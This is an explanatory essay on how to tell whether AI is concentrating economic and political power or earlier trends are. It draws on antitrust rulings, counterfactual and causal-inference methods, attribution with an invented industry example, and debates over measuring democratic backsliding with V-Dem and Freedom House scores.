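# Is AI concentrating power, or are earlier trends? How to tell the difference

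## What it means to say that AI is concentrating power

Concentration of power is a rise in the share of economic, political or coercive power that a few people, firms or states hold. Many researchers and campaigners, and some executives of AI companies, think artificial intelligence is causing such a rise. A handful of firms supply the chips and computing that AI runs on, some governments use AI to watch their citizens, and only a few countries have companies that can train the leading models. But much of this began earlier. The large technology platforms dominated their markets before chatbots were available to the public, and democracy was already declining in many countries. So if power becomes more concentrated as AI spreads, it is still an open question whether AI is the cause. The problem of attribution is how to determine how much of an observed change a given cause produced.

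The answer matters because a remedy has to act on the cause. If a legislature restricts AI training to weaken the firms that do it, but those firms draw their power from cloud-computing businesses and distribution contracts they established earlier, the restriction will leave most of that power in place. Conversely, if power comes from AI letting owners do without employees, breaking up an old platform won't fix the problem, because whoever buys the pieces can do without employees too.

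American courts have had to address this problem explicitly in antitrust cases. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search through contracts that made its search engine the default in browsers and on phones. The Justice Department and a group of states then asked for many remedies, including a forced sale of the Chrome browser. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order the sale because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. Remedies range from an order to stop the unlawful conduct to a breakup, and Mehta held that harsher ones require stronger evidence of causation. Google wanted a stricter rule that would make the plaintiffs prove it would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. Mehta rejected that rule because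 nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed without them over more than ten years.

That dispute was about the effect of Google's contracts, not AI's effect on concentration. But the same reasoning applies to AI. The more harm a misdirected remedy would do, the stronger the evidence of cause should be. The case also shows how power in an older market can carry over into a new one. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's AI app, Gemini, because he wanted to keep dominance in search from spreading to generative AI (systems that produce text and images). The states think this is too weak. They told the appeals court that Google can still buy future default placements with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026,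 *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Whose power, and over whom

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt the wording from the sociologist Max Weber. The definition covers a firm that dictates terms to its customers and a government that jails its critics. It also covers what they call epistemic power, or control over what people know and believe.

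Power can be highly concentrated without becoming more so. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. Both figures describe how power is spread at one moment, so they can't show whether it is becoming more or less concentrated, let alone why.

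Another problem is that some definitions already include AI as the cause. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme form of AI-driven concentration as a scenario in which AI enables a small group to lastingly disempower most people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, likewise defines its risk category as "AI-driven" concentration of power and resources. These definitions are a sensible way to describe a danger, but they can't help determine whether AI is causing power to concentrate, because anything that fits them has AI as its cause by definition. One expert in the survey cited as "fairly conclusive" the share of the S&P 500 stock index that belongs to its ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies. The figure shows that stock-market value has gathered in a few firms. But Google and Microsoft were giants well before investors thought of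 them as AI companies, and the figure would look much the same whether AI had enriched them or they had moved into AI with money they already had.

It also matters whose power is rising. Four cases need separate evidence.

Most discussion concerns the firms that build AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The market for AI models looks more competitive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes dynamism among leading developers and falling prices for a given quality of model. These findings are compatible because they concern different layers of the industry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints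 in the AI supply chain, argues that research on concentration in AI has looked mostly at the models and too little at the inputs they depend on.

AI could also concentrate power in the industries that use it, such as banking or retail. One worry is that the biggest adopters will outgrow their competitors. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between states, companies, citizens and AI systems, argues that economic power also concentrates when firms use AI to cut costs and workers have no say in it and no share of the gains, even as productivity rises. Power could therefore move from an industry's employees to its owners while market shares stayed the same, so market share statistics would not show the shift.

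States can also gain power relative to other states. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), only a few countries, including the United States and China, had companies able to train models at the largest scale in 2025. This advantage can become political power through a mechanism older than AI. *Artificial Intelligence* traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can make smaller partners dependent on its trade and then exploit that dependence. A state with jurisdiction over a central point in a network, such as a chip supplier, can cut off its adversaries or collect information from what passes through.

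The remaining case is the power of rulers relative to their own citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of social unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local unrest led to more purchases, which reduced later unrest. The study covers only one technology in one country, but it provides evidence of an effect, which most claims in this area lack.

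The four cases can move in opposite directions. If ten countries of equal strength replaced today's two leaders in AI, power would be less concentrated among states, but all ten could still be police states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) refers to both kinds of concentration, "within and between countries". In practice, the cases also contribute to one another. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Luigi Zingales (2017), who argues that a firm that dominates its market has the money and the incentive to seek political influence, which then protects its dominance. One expert in the 272-person survey imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. That scenario links the concentration of power in firms to its concentration in a government, and each step needs evidence.

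### When AI begins

Whether AI is concentrating power depends on what "AI" refers to, which has changed over time. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took off around 2012. Chatbots reached the public in late 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, became capable enough to matter for this question in 2025 and 2026.

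The data in the Chinese facial-recognition study start in the early 2010s. If AI begins in 2012, the study is evidence of what AI does for autocrats, but if AI begins with ChatGPT, the same finding belongs to the prior trend, the path that an outcome was already on before the technology arrived. The choice of start date also matters for firms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* how those companies moved around 2012 to protect their advantages and hire talent, once it became clear that more data and computing produced better models. These moves are part of AI's effect under the early date, but under the late date they are background, which makes AI look less important.

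Neither start date is simply correct. An early one provides many years of outcomes to study, but it mixes AI's effects with those of everything else that happened in those years, including the low interest rates and lax regulation that the institute says benefited the same firms. Starting in 2025 reduces this problem but leaves almost no data, since many measures of political and economic power come out only once a year.

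A product's release date also doesn't show when it began to affect anyone's power. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) compares the two Google rulings. The 286-page decision from 2024 mentions ChatGPT twice, while the 2025 decision mentions it 28 times. Nobody at the earlier trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the later hearing focused on that threat. Even then, Judge Mehta found that no rival had taken market share from Google. Chatbots therefore began to matter for search in 2022 if we go by ChatGPT's release, in 2025 if we go by their prominence in the case, and not yet if we go by market share.

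An analyst should choose the starting date based on the claimed mechanism. A claim about automated surveillance should start with facial recognition, a claim about competition in search should start with chatbots, and a claim that owners no longer need workers should start with AI agents. The analyst should also fix the date before anyone looks at the results, because someone who chooses among three plausible dates afterwards can usually find one that gives the preferred answer.

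### Four explanations

Some writers argue that AI is a new cause of concentrated power. 80,000 Hours distinguishes it from mills and printing presses because it could automate many kinds of labour at once. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) calls the ability to delegate to AI agents at scale a "genuinely novel source of inequality", as contests between people turn into contests between their agents. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that no earlier technological era produced a comparable concentration of economic power, and that control of the market is turning into control over its rules. Angelo (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is uncomfortable with how concentrated power in the industry has become. If these writers are right, a remedy that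 ignores AI will fail to address one of the causes of concentration.

Others say that AI continues an older trend. The AI Now Institute argues that ChatGPT's arrival reinforced the "bigger-is-better" approach that already suited the dominant firms more than it broke with the past. It notes that challengers seemed ready to disrupt the market at the start of 2023. Two years later, Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) likewise described incumbents "exploiting existing monopoly power" to position themselves in AI. On this view, existing tools such as competition law are the useful ones.

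A third group thinks that AI speeds up an older trend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that advantages in digital markets already tended to compound and that AI accelerates the process. This is probably the easiest position to agree with and the hardest to test, because a test requires estimates of how fast power was concentrating before AI and how fast it is concentrating now, and a trend can steepen for reasons unrelated to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also says that AI's compounding advantages are unlike those of previous technologies, which comes close to calling AI a new cause.

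The last explanation is that concentrated power came first and produced AI. Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the celebrated AI advances of the preceding decade came mainly from data and computing that a few large corporations already held, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. If so, the most powerful firms would also be the leading AI firms even if AI had added nothing to their power. Powerful states have also helped produce AI. In the 2021 working-paper version of the facial-recognition study, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms with government contracts went on to innovate more, for commercial customers as well as for the state. The regime's wish for control helped create the technology, which then strengthened the regime.

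That last result is a reason not to assume that only one of the explanations can be true. Whittaker, too, thinks that reliance on AI now gives tech firms inordinate power, whatever its origins. The AI Now Institute holds at least three of the four positions in a single report, where it also says that dominant firms "constituted" the field of AI and that AI adds "new dynamics and accelerants". These positions are compatible, because a company can grow rich before AI, build AI because it is rich, and grow richer still as a result. It is more useful to debate how much each step contributed, in a particular case and from a particular date.

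### During a crisis, or because of it

Political scientists have faced a very similar problem when studying crises. Guasti and Buštíková's *Pandemic power grab* (2022) asks whether democratic decay in Europe happened *during* the Covid-19 pandemic or *due to* it, and attributes most of it to trends from before 2019. Likewise, power may have become more concentrated while AI was spreading without AI being the cause. The methods that researchers use to study storms and pandemics offer a way to tell whether it was.

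The comparison with a crisis is weak in some places, however. Covid-19 reached most of the world within a few months, so a country's record up to 2019 shows what it was like without the pandemic. AI has no equivalent cutoff year, because it spreads gradually, at different speeds in different places, and people act on what they expect of it before it arrives.

A crisis also usually ends, and researchers can then check whether power has returned to where it was. Sometimes it hasn't, and governments have a long record of using emergency measures to expand their authority. This is why *The Digital Gorilla* recommends clauses that shut emergency AI systems down automatically. AI has no comparable end point in sight, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. An estimate of what facial recognition did for local governments in the 2010s is therefore weak evidence of what AI agents will do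 for a head of state.

The most important difference is that a hurricane's path doesn't depend on who holds power on the coast, whereas AI is the work of some of the world's most powerful firms and states, which had much of that power before they built it. Comparing heavily exposed places with lightly exposed ones therefore works well for hurricanes but is less reliable for AI, because the heavily exposed places may have been developing differently even before AI.

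## Stating the claim as a comparison with a world without AI

Anyone who says that AI is concentrating power is comparing the actual world with an imagined one in which AI is missing or different. Statisticians call this imagined world a counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so a researcher has to describe it precisely and then estimate what would have happened in it.

According to Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, describing an effect requires a population, at least two courses of action that someone could have taken, and an outcome measured at a stated time. The effect is the difference or ratio between the outcomes of two of those actions. On this view, "the effect of smoking a pack a day" means nothing without a comparison, because a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs.

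To be testable, the claim that AI is concentrating power needs to specify who holds the power, what outcome is measured, over what period, and what alternative it is compared with. A testable version would be that the five largest grocery chains in the United States had a larger share of sales in 2026 than they would have had if no grocer had used machine learning after 2015. A claim about rulers might be that a particular government faced fewer protests between 2020 and 2025 than it would have if its police had kept their cameras but lacked facial recognition software.

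Comparing conditions before and after an event can mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of the event. Greenland gives the example of Yugoslavia revoking Kosovo's autonomy in 1988. To find the effect on deaths in 1999, a researcher would need the 1999 death rate in a Kosovo that had kept its autonomy. Using the 1988 rate instead produces an error equal to the change that would have happened anyway in those eleven years. Greenland calls this error confounding.

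An invented industry illustrates the same point. Its five largest firms start with 20% of sales and would have stayed there if nothing had changed. An earlier trend, such as a wave of mergers, would have raised their share to 30% by itself, and AI alone would have raised it to 24%. Both happened, and their share is now 42%.

| Top-five share of sales | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the earlier trend | 20% | 24% |
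| With the earlier trend | 30% | 42% |

AI caused 12 points of the 22-point rise, and the other 10 would have happened without it. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 22 to AI.

### Which world without AI?

The 12 points come from comparing the industry with one that had the same mergers and no AI. We could also compare it with a world that has just as much AI, spread more widely, perhaps because small firms can rent the best systems on the same terms as large ones. If the top five would have had 35% in that world (also an invented figure), then 7 points come from the large firms' better access to AI. A campaigner for cheap access can hope to remove only those 7 points.

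We could also compare today's economy with a less concentrated one in which AI still arrived. The top-five share there is 24%, 18 points lower than it is now. Because both economies have AI, the 18 points measure the effect of the mergers in an economy with AI, not the effect of AI.

These figures don't show which world would be better to live in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares concentrated access to AI with wider access and argues that neither is automatically safe, since powerful capabilities may be harder to monitor and govern when many people have them.

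Even "no AI" is vague, because it doesn't specify why AI is absent. Greenland describes a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. How long he would have lived without the cancer depends on how he avoided it. If he had never smoked, he would perhaps have lived much longer, because his other risks would have been lower too. If chemotherapy had cured the tumour, his damaged arteries might have killed him soon afterwards. Likewise, if deep learning had never worked, the money now in data centres would have gone somewhere else. If governments had banned chatbots in 2023, the same firms would still have had their chips, engineers and recommendation algorithms.

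Some epidemiologists conclude that nobody should attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without saying how people would have lost the weight, because exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this rule would limit the study of causes to the study of interventions. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?* also defends treating conditions as causes, citing the philosopher J. L. Mackie. For history, it seems good enough to compare the world with one without AI and leave open how AI would have been removed, provided that the plausible ways of removing it give similar answers. A legislature needs to specify the intervention, because it can only enact a particular measure.

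A researcher must also decide what else to remove along with the cause. English courts faced this problem after a hurricane damaged both a hotel in New Orleans and the city around it. The hotel's insurer argued that the hotel would have lost its guests even if it had been undamaged, because the city was wrecked, and in 2010 the insurer won. The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case about businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, overruled that decision. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who gave the main judgment, had both sided with the insurer in the hotel case. They now held that an insurer estimating what a business would have earned may adjust only for trends unconnected with the pandemic.

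That ruling rests on what the insurance policies were for, so it does not settle how to study AI. But anyone studying AI faces the same choice. Suppose one grocery chain had gone without AI while its rivals kept theirs. It would probably have lost customers, which makes its AI appear to have a large effect on its market share. But if no chain had AI, market shares might be almost the same as today.

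### Starting, speeding up, redirecting and locking in

People who agree on what would have happened without AI may still make different claims about what AI did. AI started a rise in concentration if the share would have stayed flat without it. In the invented industry, AI didn't start the rise, because the mergers were already pushing the share up.

AI did speed up the rise there, but the size of its effect depends on the date. If the mergers would have taken the five firms to 42% by 2035 anyway, AI's effect is 12 points in 2026 and could be zero nine years later. So a testable version of the speed-up claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* has to include an estimate of when power would have become equally concentrated without AI. *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States* (Johnson, 2016) discusses a similar problem in criminal law, the liability of defendants who hasten a result "even by a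 moment". For concentrated power, it matters how much sooner the result comes, since nine years may be long enough to pass a law.

AI could also change who benefits without changing how concentrated power is. If AI helps two newcomers replace two of the top five firms but the top five's combined share stays at 30%, power has shifted among large firms and a measure of concentration will show no effect. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* fears that AI resources are centralising in the global north, which would leave the global south slower to respond and further behind. The top-five share would not show this either if all five firms were northern to begin with.

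The hardest claim to test is that AI makes concentration permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that the concentration now under way will be nearly impossible to reverse, and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the possibility of "infinitely stable dictatorships". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that leading countries or companies could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. A dictator may already hold almost all political power, so measuring the share held today does little to test such claims. Testing them requires comparing how well power survives shocks with AI and without it, such as how much of a firm's dominance remains after a court order or the arrival of a strong new rival, or how many years a regime lasts after an economic crash. This evidence takes years to accumulate.

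### The parts an earlier trend can play

A causal diagram joins names with arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. Three names are enough here: the earlier trend, AI adoption and the top-five share.

Suppose arrows run from the trend to both AI adoption and the share. Large chains were already winning customers, and their profits let them buy AI sooner. Chains with AI would then be growing faster than chains without it even if the software had no effect. The trend is a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them move together. It is right to adjust for the trend, and a researcher can do so by comparing chains that were growing at the same rate before they adopted AI.

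*On the definition of a confounder* (2013) shows that adjusting for a variable that correlates with both AI and concentration can make an estimate worse. For example, firms got press coverage before AI when their bosses were keen on technology, which later led them to adopt AI, and when they took over rivals, which also raised their market share. So coverage correlates with both AI adoption and market share, although it causes neither. Among firms with equal coverage, those with keen bosses will tend to have made fewer takeovers, because either a keen boss or a takeover is enough to attract coverage. Comparing only firms with equal coverage therefore understates AI's effect on market share.

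Now suppose the arrows form a line, from the trend to AI adoption and from AI adoption to the share. A growing firm used its profits to buy AI, and the AI helped it win customers. AI adoption is then a mediator, a step through which an earlier cause acts. A researcher who wants the whole effect of the trend must not hold AI adoption constant. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) gives the example of training that helps teachers interact with their pupils, which helps the pupils develop. If a researcher adjusts for the interaction, the benefit of the training disappears from the results. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that the cause itself has affected almost always a bad idea.

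Subtracting the trend can also hide AI's effect. Suppose mergers raised the top-five share by one point a year until there were no companies left to buy, and AI then raised it by one point a year. A researcher who extends the old trend and subtracts it will find that AI had no effect, even though the rise would have stopped without it. The same error occurs if the trend is measured with data from after AI's arrival, such as a cloud company's 2024 revenue, which already includes AI's contribution.

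Sometimes a comparison is biased whether or not it adjusts for a variable. For example, good management might lead a firm both to adopt AI early and to earn more from its cloud business, and nobody has a reliable measure of good management. Adjusting for cloud revenue then removes part of AI's effect, but not adjusting for it mixes the effect of management into the estimate. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021) proposes estimating both errors and accepting the smaller. In its worked case, one error is constant while the other changes with the level of the treatment, so the better choice could be different for light and heavy users of AI.

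Finally, the trend can change how much AI affects concentration. In the invented industry, AI adds 4 points without the mergers and 12 points with them, perhaps because merged firms have more data. A study that estimates a single effect for AI and adjusts for the trend separately will report a figure between the two. If AI raised concentration in consolidated industries and lowered it by the same amount in fragmented ones, the average effect could be zero even though AI changed concentration in every industry.

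### Dividing up a rise that has two causes

In the invented industry, the rise is 22 points. AI alone would have produced 4 of them and the trend alone 10. The remaining 8 are the interaction, the part of the rise that appears only when both causes are present.

Removing AI lowers the share from 42% to 30%, a fall of 12 points, or 55% of the rise. Removing the trend instead lowers it to 24%, a fall of 18 points, or 82% of the rise. These percentages add up to 136% because each removal also removes the interaction, so both count the same 8 points. The same problem occurs in real studies. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) cites research on a childhood brain tumour that attributed 55.8% of cases to birthweight and 52.1% to mothers eating processed lunchmeat, but only 79.1% to the two combined.

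One way to make the shares add up is to introduce the causes one at a time. If AI comes first, it gets 4 points and the trend gets 18. If the trend comes first, it gets 10 and AI gets 12. The Shapley method, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's gains among its members, averages each cause's share over every order. AI gets (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 points and the trend gets (18 + 10) / 2 = 14, which add up to 22.

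Epidemiologists use the same average for diseases with many causes. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell applied it to ten risk factors for stroke in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020). Ten factors have over 3.6 million possible orders, so they sampled 10,000 at random. The factors together accounted for 88.6% of strokes. Physical inactivity is an early cause that acts partly through later ones such as blood pressure, and its share fell from 19.5% to 16.5% when the model ignored those indirect effects.

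With two causes, the Shapley method gives each cause half of the interaction. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the industry makes it the correct split, since neither cause produces any of those 8 points without the other. Mason and Tu prefer to assign credit in the order the causes act, which here would give the trend 10 points and AI 12. They also quote a criticism that such averages do not describe realistic scenarios, because they assume that one risk factor disappears completely while the others stay the same.

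The size of the interaction depends on the scale, meaning whether the separate effects are expected to add or multiply. The trend multiplies the top-five share by 1.5 and AI multiplies it by 1.2, so if the effects simply multiplied, the share would be 36%. The interaction is 6 points when measured from that figure, compared with 8 points when the effects are added. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes both scales and warns that neither reveals a particular mechanism.

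Measuring how much of the variation between industries each cause explains does not solve the problem either. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's objection to this method in genetics, which was that the split between genes and environment depends on which genes and environments are in the sample. Likewise, if every industry adopted AI to the same degree, AI would explain none of the variation between them, even if it had made all of them more concentrated.

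So the useful split depends on the decision.

| Decision | Relevant figure |
|---|---|
| Restrict AI and leave the older sources of power alone | 12 points |
| Undo the earlier trend and leave AI alone | 18 points |
| Do both | 22 points |
| Restrict AI after undoing the trend | 4 points |
| Divide one bill, or the blame, between the two causes | 8 for AI, 14 for the trend |

The row about restricting AI after undoing the trend illustrates what *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* recommends for measures that governments introduce one after another. But every figure in the table describes an industry in which the cause was never present. Ferguson and colleagues note that "removal" has this meaning in their method too. Firms that lost AI tomorrow would keep the customers, cash and data it had already brought them, so a ban would probably achieve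 less than 12 points, at least at first.

The table also assumes that neither cause produced the other. If the trend created AI, as Whittaker's argument about corporate data and computing suggests, then without the trend there would be no AI and the share would be 20%. The trend would be responsible for all 22 points, and AI would still be responsible for 12 of them. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) discuss a four-way division for such cases in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Here, the trend produces 10 points without AI, 4 through AI's separate effect, and 8 through its interaction with the AI it created. The fourth part, the trend's interaction with AI that would have existed anyway, is zero.

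### When either cause would have been enough

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who died after taking heroin, oxycodone and other drugs. Two experts said the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say he would have lived without it. The Court held that this was not enough to give the dealer the 20-year minimum sentence for a death that "results from" a drug. Justice Scalia compared the case to a baseball game in which the first batter hits a home run. The home run causes a 1–0 victory, but nobody would say that it caused a 5–2 victory.

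A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause, since the 1–0 victory also needed good pitching. As Kathleen Bradish described it on a TechFreedom podcast (2025), the strict rule that Google wanted for remedies blurred that distinction by requiring the unlawful conduct to be the only reason for the monopoly. By that standard, AI could never be responsible for concentration in an industry that was already consolidating.

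The but-for test gives strange results when either cause would have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Whether this happens in the invented industry depends on the top-five share at which a regulator calls it "concentrated". If the threshold is 40%, both AI and the trend are but-for causes, because removing either brings the share below it. If the threshold is 25%, only the trend is. If it is 22%, neither is, because either alone would have pushed the share above it. Measuring the share in percentage points avoids this problem here, but some outcomes are all or nothing. If a loyal secret police and facial recognition could each have stopped an uprising alone, the test implies that neither did.

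Criminal courts have a special rule for such cases. When one attacker fatally stabs a victim and another, acting independently, fatally shoots the victim at the same moment, both are generally guilty of homicide. *Burrage* mentions the rule without accepting or rejecting it. The INUS test is one attempt by philosophers to define a cause in a way that works for every case, and *Rethinking Causation in English Criminal Law* considers it as a replacement for the current legal tests. Under this test, a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. AI alone may not make five firms dominant, but AI together with data, chips and permissive merger rules might. AI would count as a cause if that combination would fail without it, even if some other combination could have produced the same result. The test does not measure how much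 of the result is due to AI.

The Covid-19 insurance case went further, because no single cause was necessary or sufficient. Many policies covered losses from cases of disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. The government closed businesses because of all the cases in the country, and would have done so without the few near any particular shop. The UK Supreme Court nonetheless treated every case that had occurred by the time of the closures as an equally effective cause of them. The same reasoning would apply to an industry in which hundreds of separate uses of AI each shift a little business to the largest firms. But a legislature still needs the but-for answer, because if removing one cause would change nothing, it has to deal with the others as well.

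Courts can also decide who bears the uncertainty. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, the company argued that the government had to prove that Netscape's browser and the Java programming language would have challenged Windows if Microsoft had not restricted their distribution. The appeals court rejected this argument because a defendant should to some degree "suffer the uncertain consequences of its own undesirable conduct", as the law firm Constantine Cannon (2016) recounts. The D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp* (2001) left doubts about causation to be considered when choosing a remedy. This approach requires a wrongdoer, and there may not be one when the question is how AI affected a whole economy. A researcher who cannot establish the counterfactual therefore has to report a range of estimates.

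## Choosing a measure of power and checking that the change is real

A constant error in a measure does little harm to the study of a trend. A democracy score that is always 0.1 too low still falls when democracy declines and rises when it recovers. But an error that grows over time can look like a real change. Suppose experts score a country at 0.70 in 2021 and 0.65 in 2026 only because they have become stricter. A researcher who trusts the scores will look for the cause of a decline that didn't happen, and AI will fit the dates well because it spread in those same years.

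### From expert ratings to the Liberal Democracy Index

Many studies of rulers' power over their citizens use the Liberal Democracy Index, a score from 0 to 1 that the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes every year. V-Dem asks over 4,200 experts narrow questions, rather than having anyone score a country's democracy as a whole (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*). For example, experts rate whether an election was free and fair on a scale from 0, if the official result had little to do with what voters wanted, to 4, if any irregularities were mostly unintentional and made no real difference.

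Experts use such scales differently, so V-Dem adjusts their answers with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them. To compare experts, V-Dem has some of them rate several countries and gives some of them the same imaginary cases. If one expert gives an imaginary country a 2 where most others give it a 3, that expert is probably strict, and the model treats the expert's 2 for a real country much like a colleague's 3. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings go up when everyone else's go down. It produces a best estimate for each question, country and year, with a range that probably contains the true value. The range is usually wider where experts disagree.

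*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues) describes how V-Dem builds these estimates into its Electoral Democracy Index. Groups of six to nine questions form scores for freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. Two more scores, which are largely factual, cover the share of citizens who can vote and whether voters choose the country's leaders, directly or indirectly. V-Dem adds the five scores in one calculation, multiplies them in another, and averages the two results. A zero on any score makes the product zero, so in that half of the index universal suffrage can't make up for completely rigged elections. The Liberal Democracy Index combines this electoral index with ratings of the rule of law, civil liberties, and the checks that courts and parliaments place on the executive.

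A researcher should take every year's score from the same release of the data. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns against comparing index values across releases, because experts join and leave, and those who stay can revise their old ratings. More seriously, V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert but not for a whole panel that becomes stricter in the same years. Knutsen and colleagues, who include V-Dem's director, acknowledge this limitation.

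### Is democracy declining, or are raters getting stricter?

Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* started the dispute over this weakness by comparing expert ratings with facts that take little judgement to record, such as who wins elections. Leaders who ban opposition parties or take over the media usually do it to stay in office. So if democracy were in serious decline around the world, incumbents should be winning more elections.

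Ruling parties lost more often as the 1990s went on, and since about 2000 the rate has shown no obvious trend. The winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They tried to get round it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, and such attempts didn't become more common. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng averaged 12 indicators, mostly about elections, into a summary index, which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been.

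They offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' ratings. One is a bias that experts share and that changes over time:

Change in average score = real change in democracy + change in shared bias

News coverage could produce such a bias. In one dataset, the number of reported attacks on democracy per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018, and better reporting may explain part of that increase. Little and Meng cite a precedent from human rights research. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that experts had come to score governments more harshly for the same conduct because monitors had become better at finding abuses.

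The other explanation is that leaders now attack democracy in ways that are harder to record. Little and Meng doubt that this is a full explanation, because subtle methods should also help leaders win elections. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to support claims of a massive global decline, but they don't claim that democracy is stable, and they accept that it has declined in Hungary and Venezuela.

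Knutsen and colleagues reply that democracies now decline mainly because elected leaders weaken courts, the press and civic groups, which election results don't capture because elections continue and look competitive. They also show that the summary index gives absurd results. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year the army seized power. China gets a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, mainly because its constitution had term limits.

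Little and Meng answer in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that nobody should use the index to score single countries. This is a fair defence if the errors cancel out in the global average, but they may not. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of the yearly country records lack at least a quarter of the indicators, and that gaps are more common where V-Dem's scores are falling. This pattern would make the average look too stable. However, their test isn't independent, because it uses V-Dem's scores to identify the declines.

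Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of bias in V-Dem's data. If experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in most countries and on most questions. Instead, 32 countries had a clear decline between 2012 and 2022, 11 had a clear improvement, and more than 100 had neither. Scores for free expression often fell, while those for vote buying and the running of elections rarely did. This is good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally, but weaker evidence against one that mainly affects countries in the news.

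Their other test is less convincing. They reasoned that experts who had become more pessimistic would lower their old scores, and found that fewer than 1.4% had revised any, with no general lean towards pessimism. But an expert who becomes stricter and leaves the old scores alone produces the false decline that Little and Meng worry about. Lowering the old scores too would remove it.

### Two further tests

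In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues estimated what democracy ratings would have been if standards had never changed. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the ratings from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares, changes of government and the right to vote. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic decline, and then used it to predict ratings for 167 countries from 2000 to 2022. If stricter raters were the only reason for the decline in ratings, the predictions should not fall.

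V-Dem's average electoral score fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022. The predicted average peaked in 2017 and had fallen by 0.011 by 2022. Both changes are small, and the predicted one is within the model's margin of error.

The result for Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, is more worrying. Its average score fell by 0.060 between 2005 and 2022, while the predicted score rose by 0.034. Weitzel and colleagues suspect a change in method. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded some questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. Social media was spreading at the time, so someone could have blamed it for a fall in scores that may have come from the change in method.

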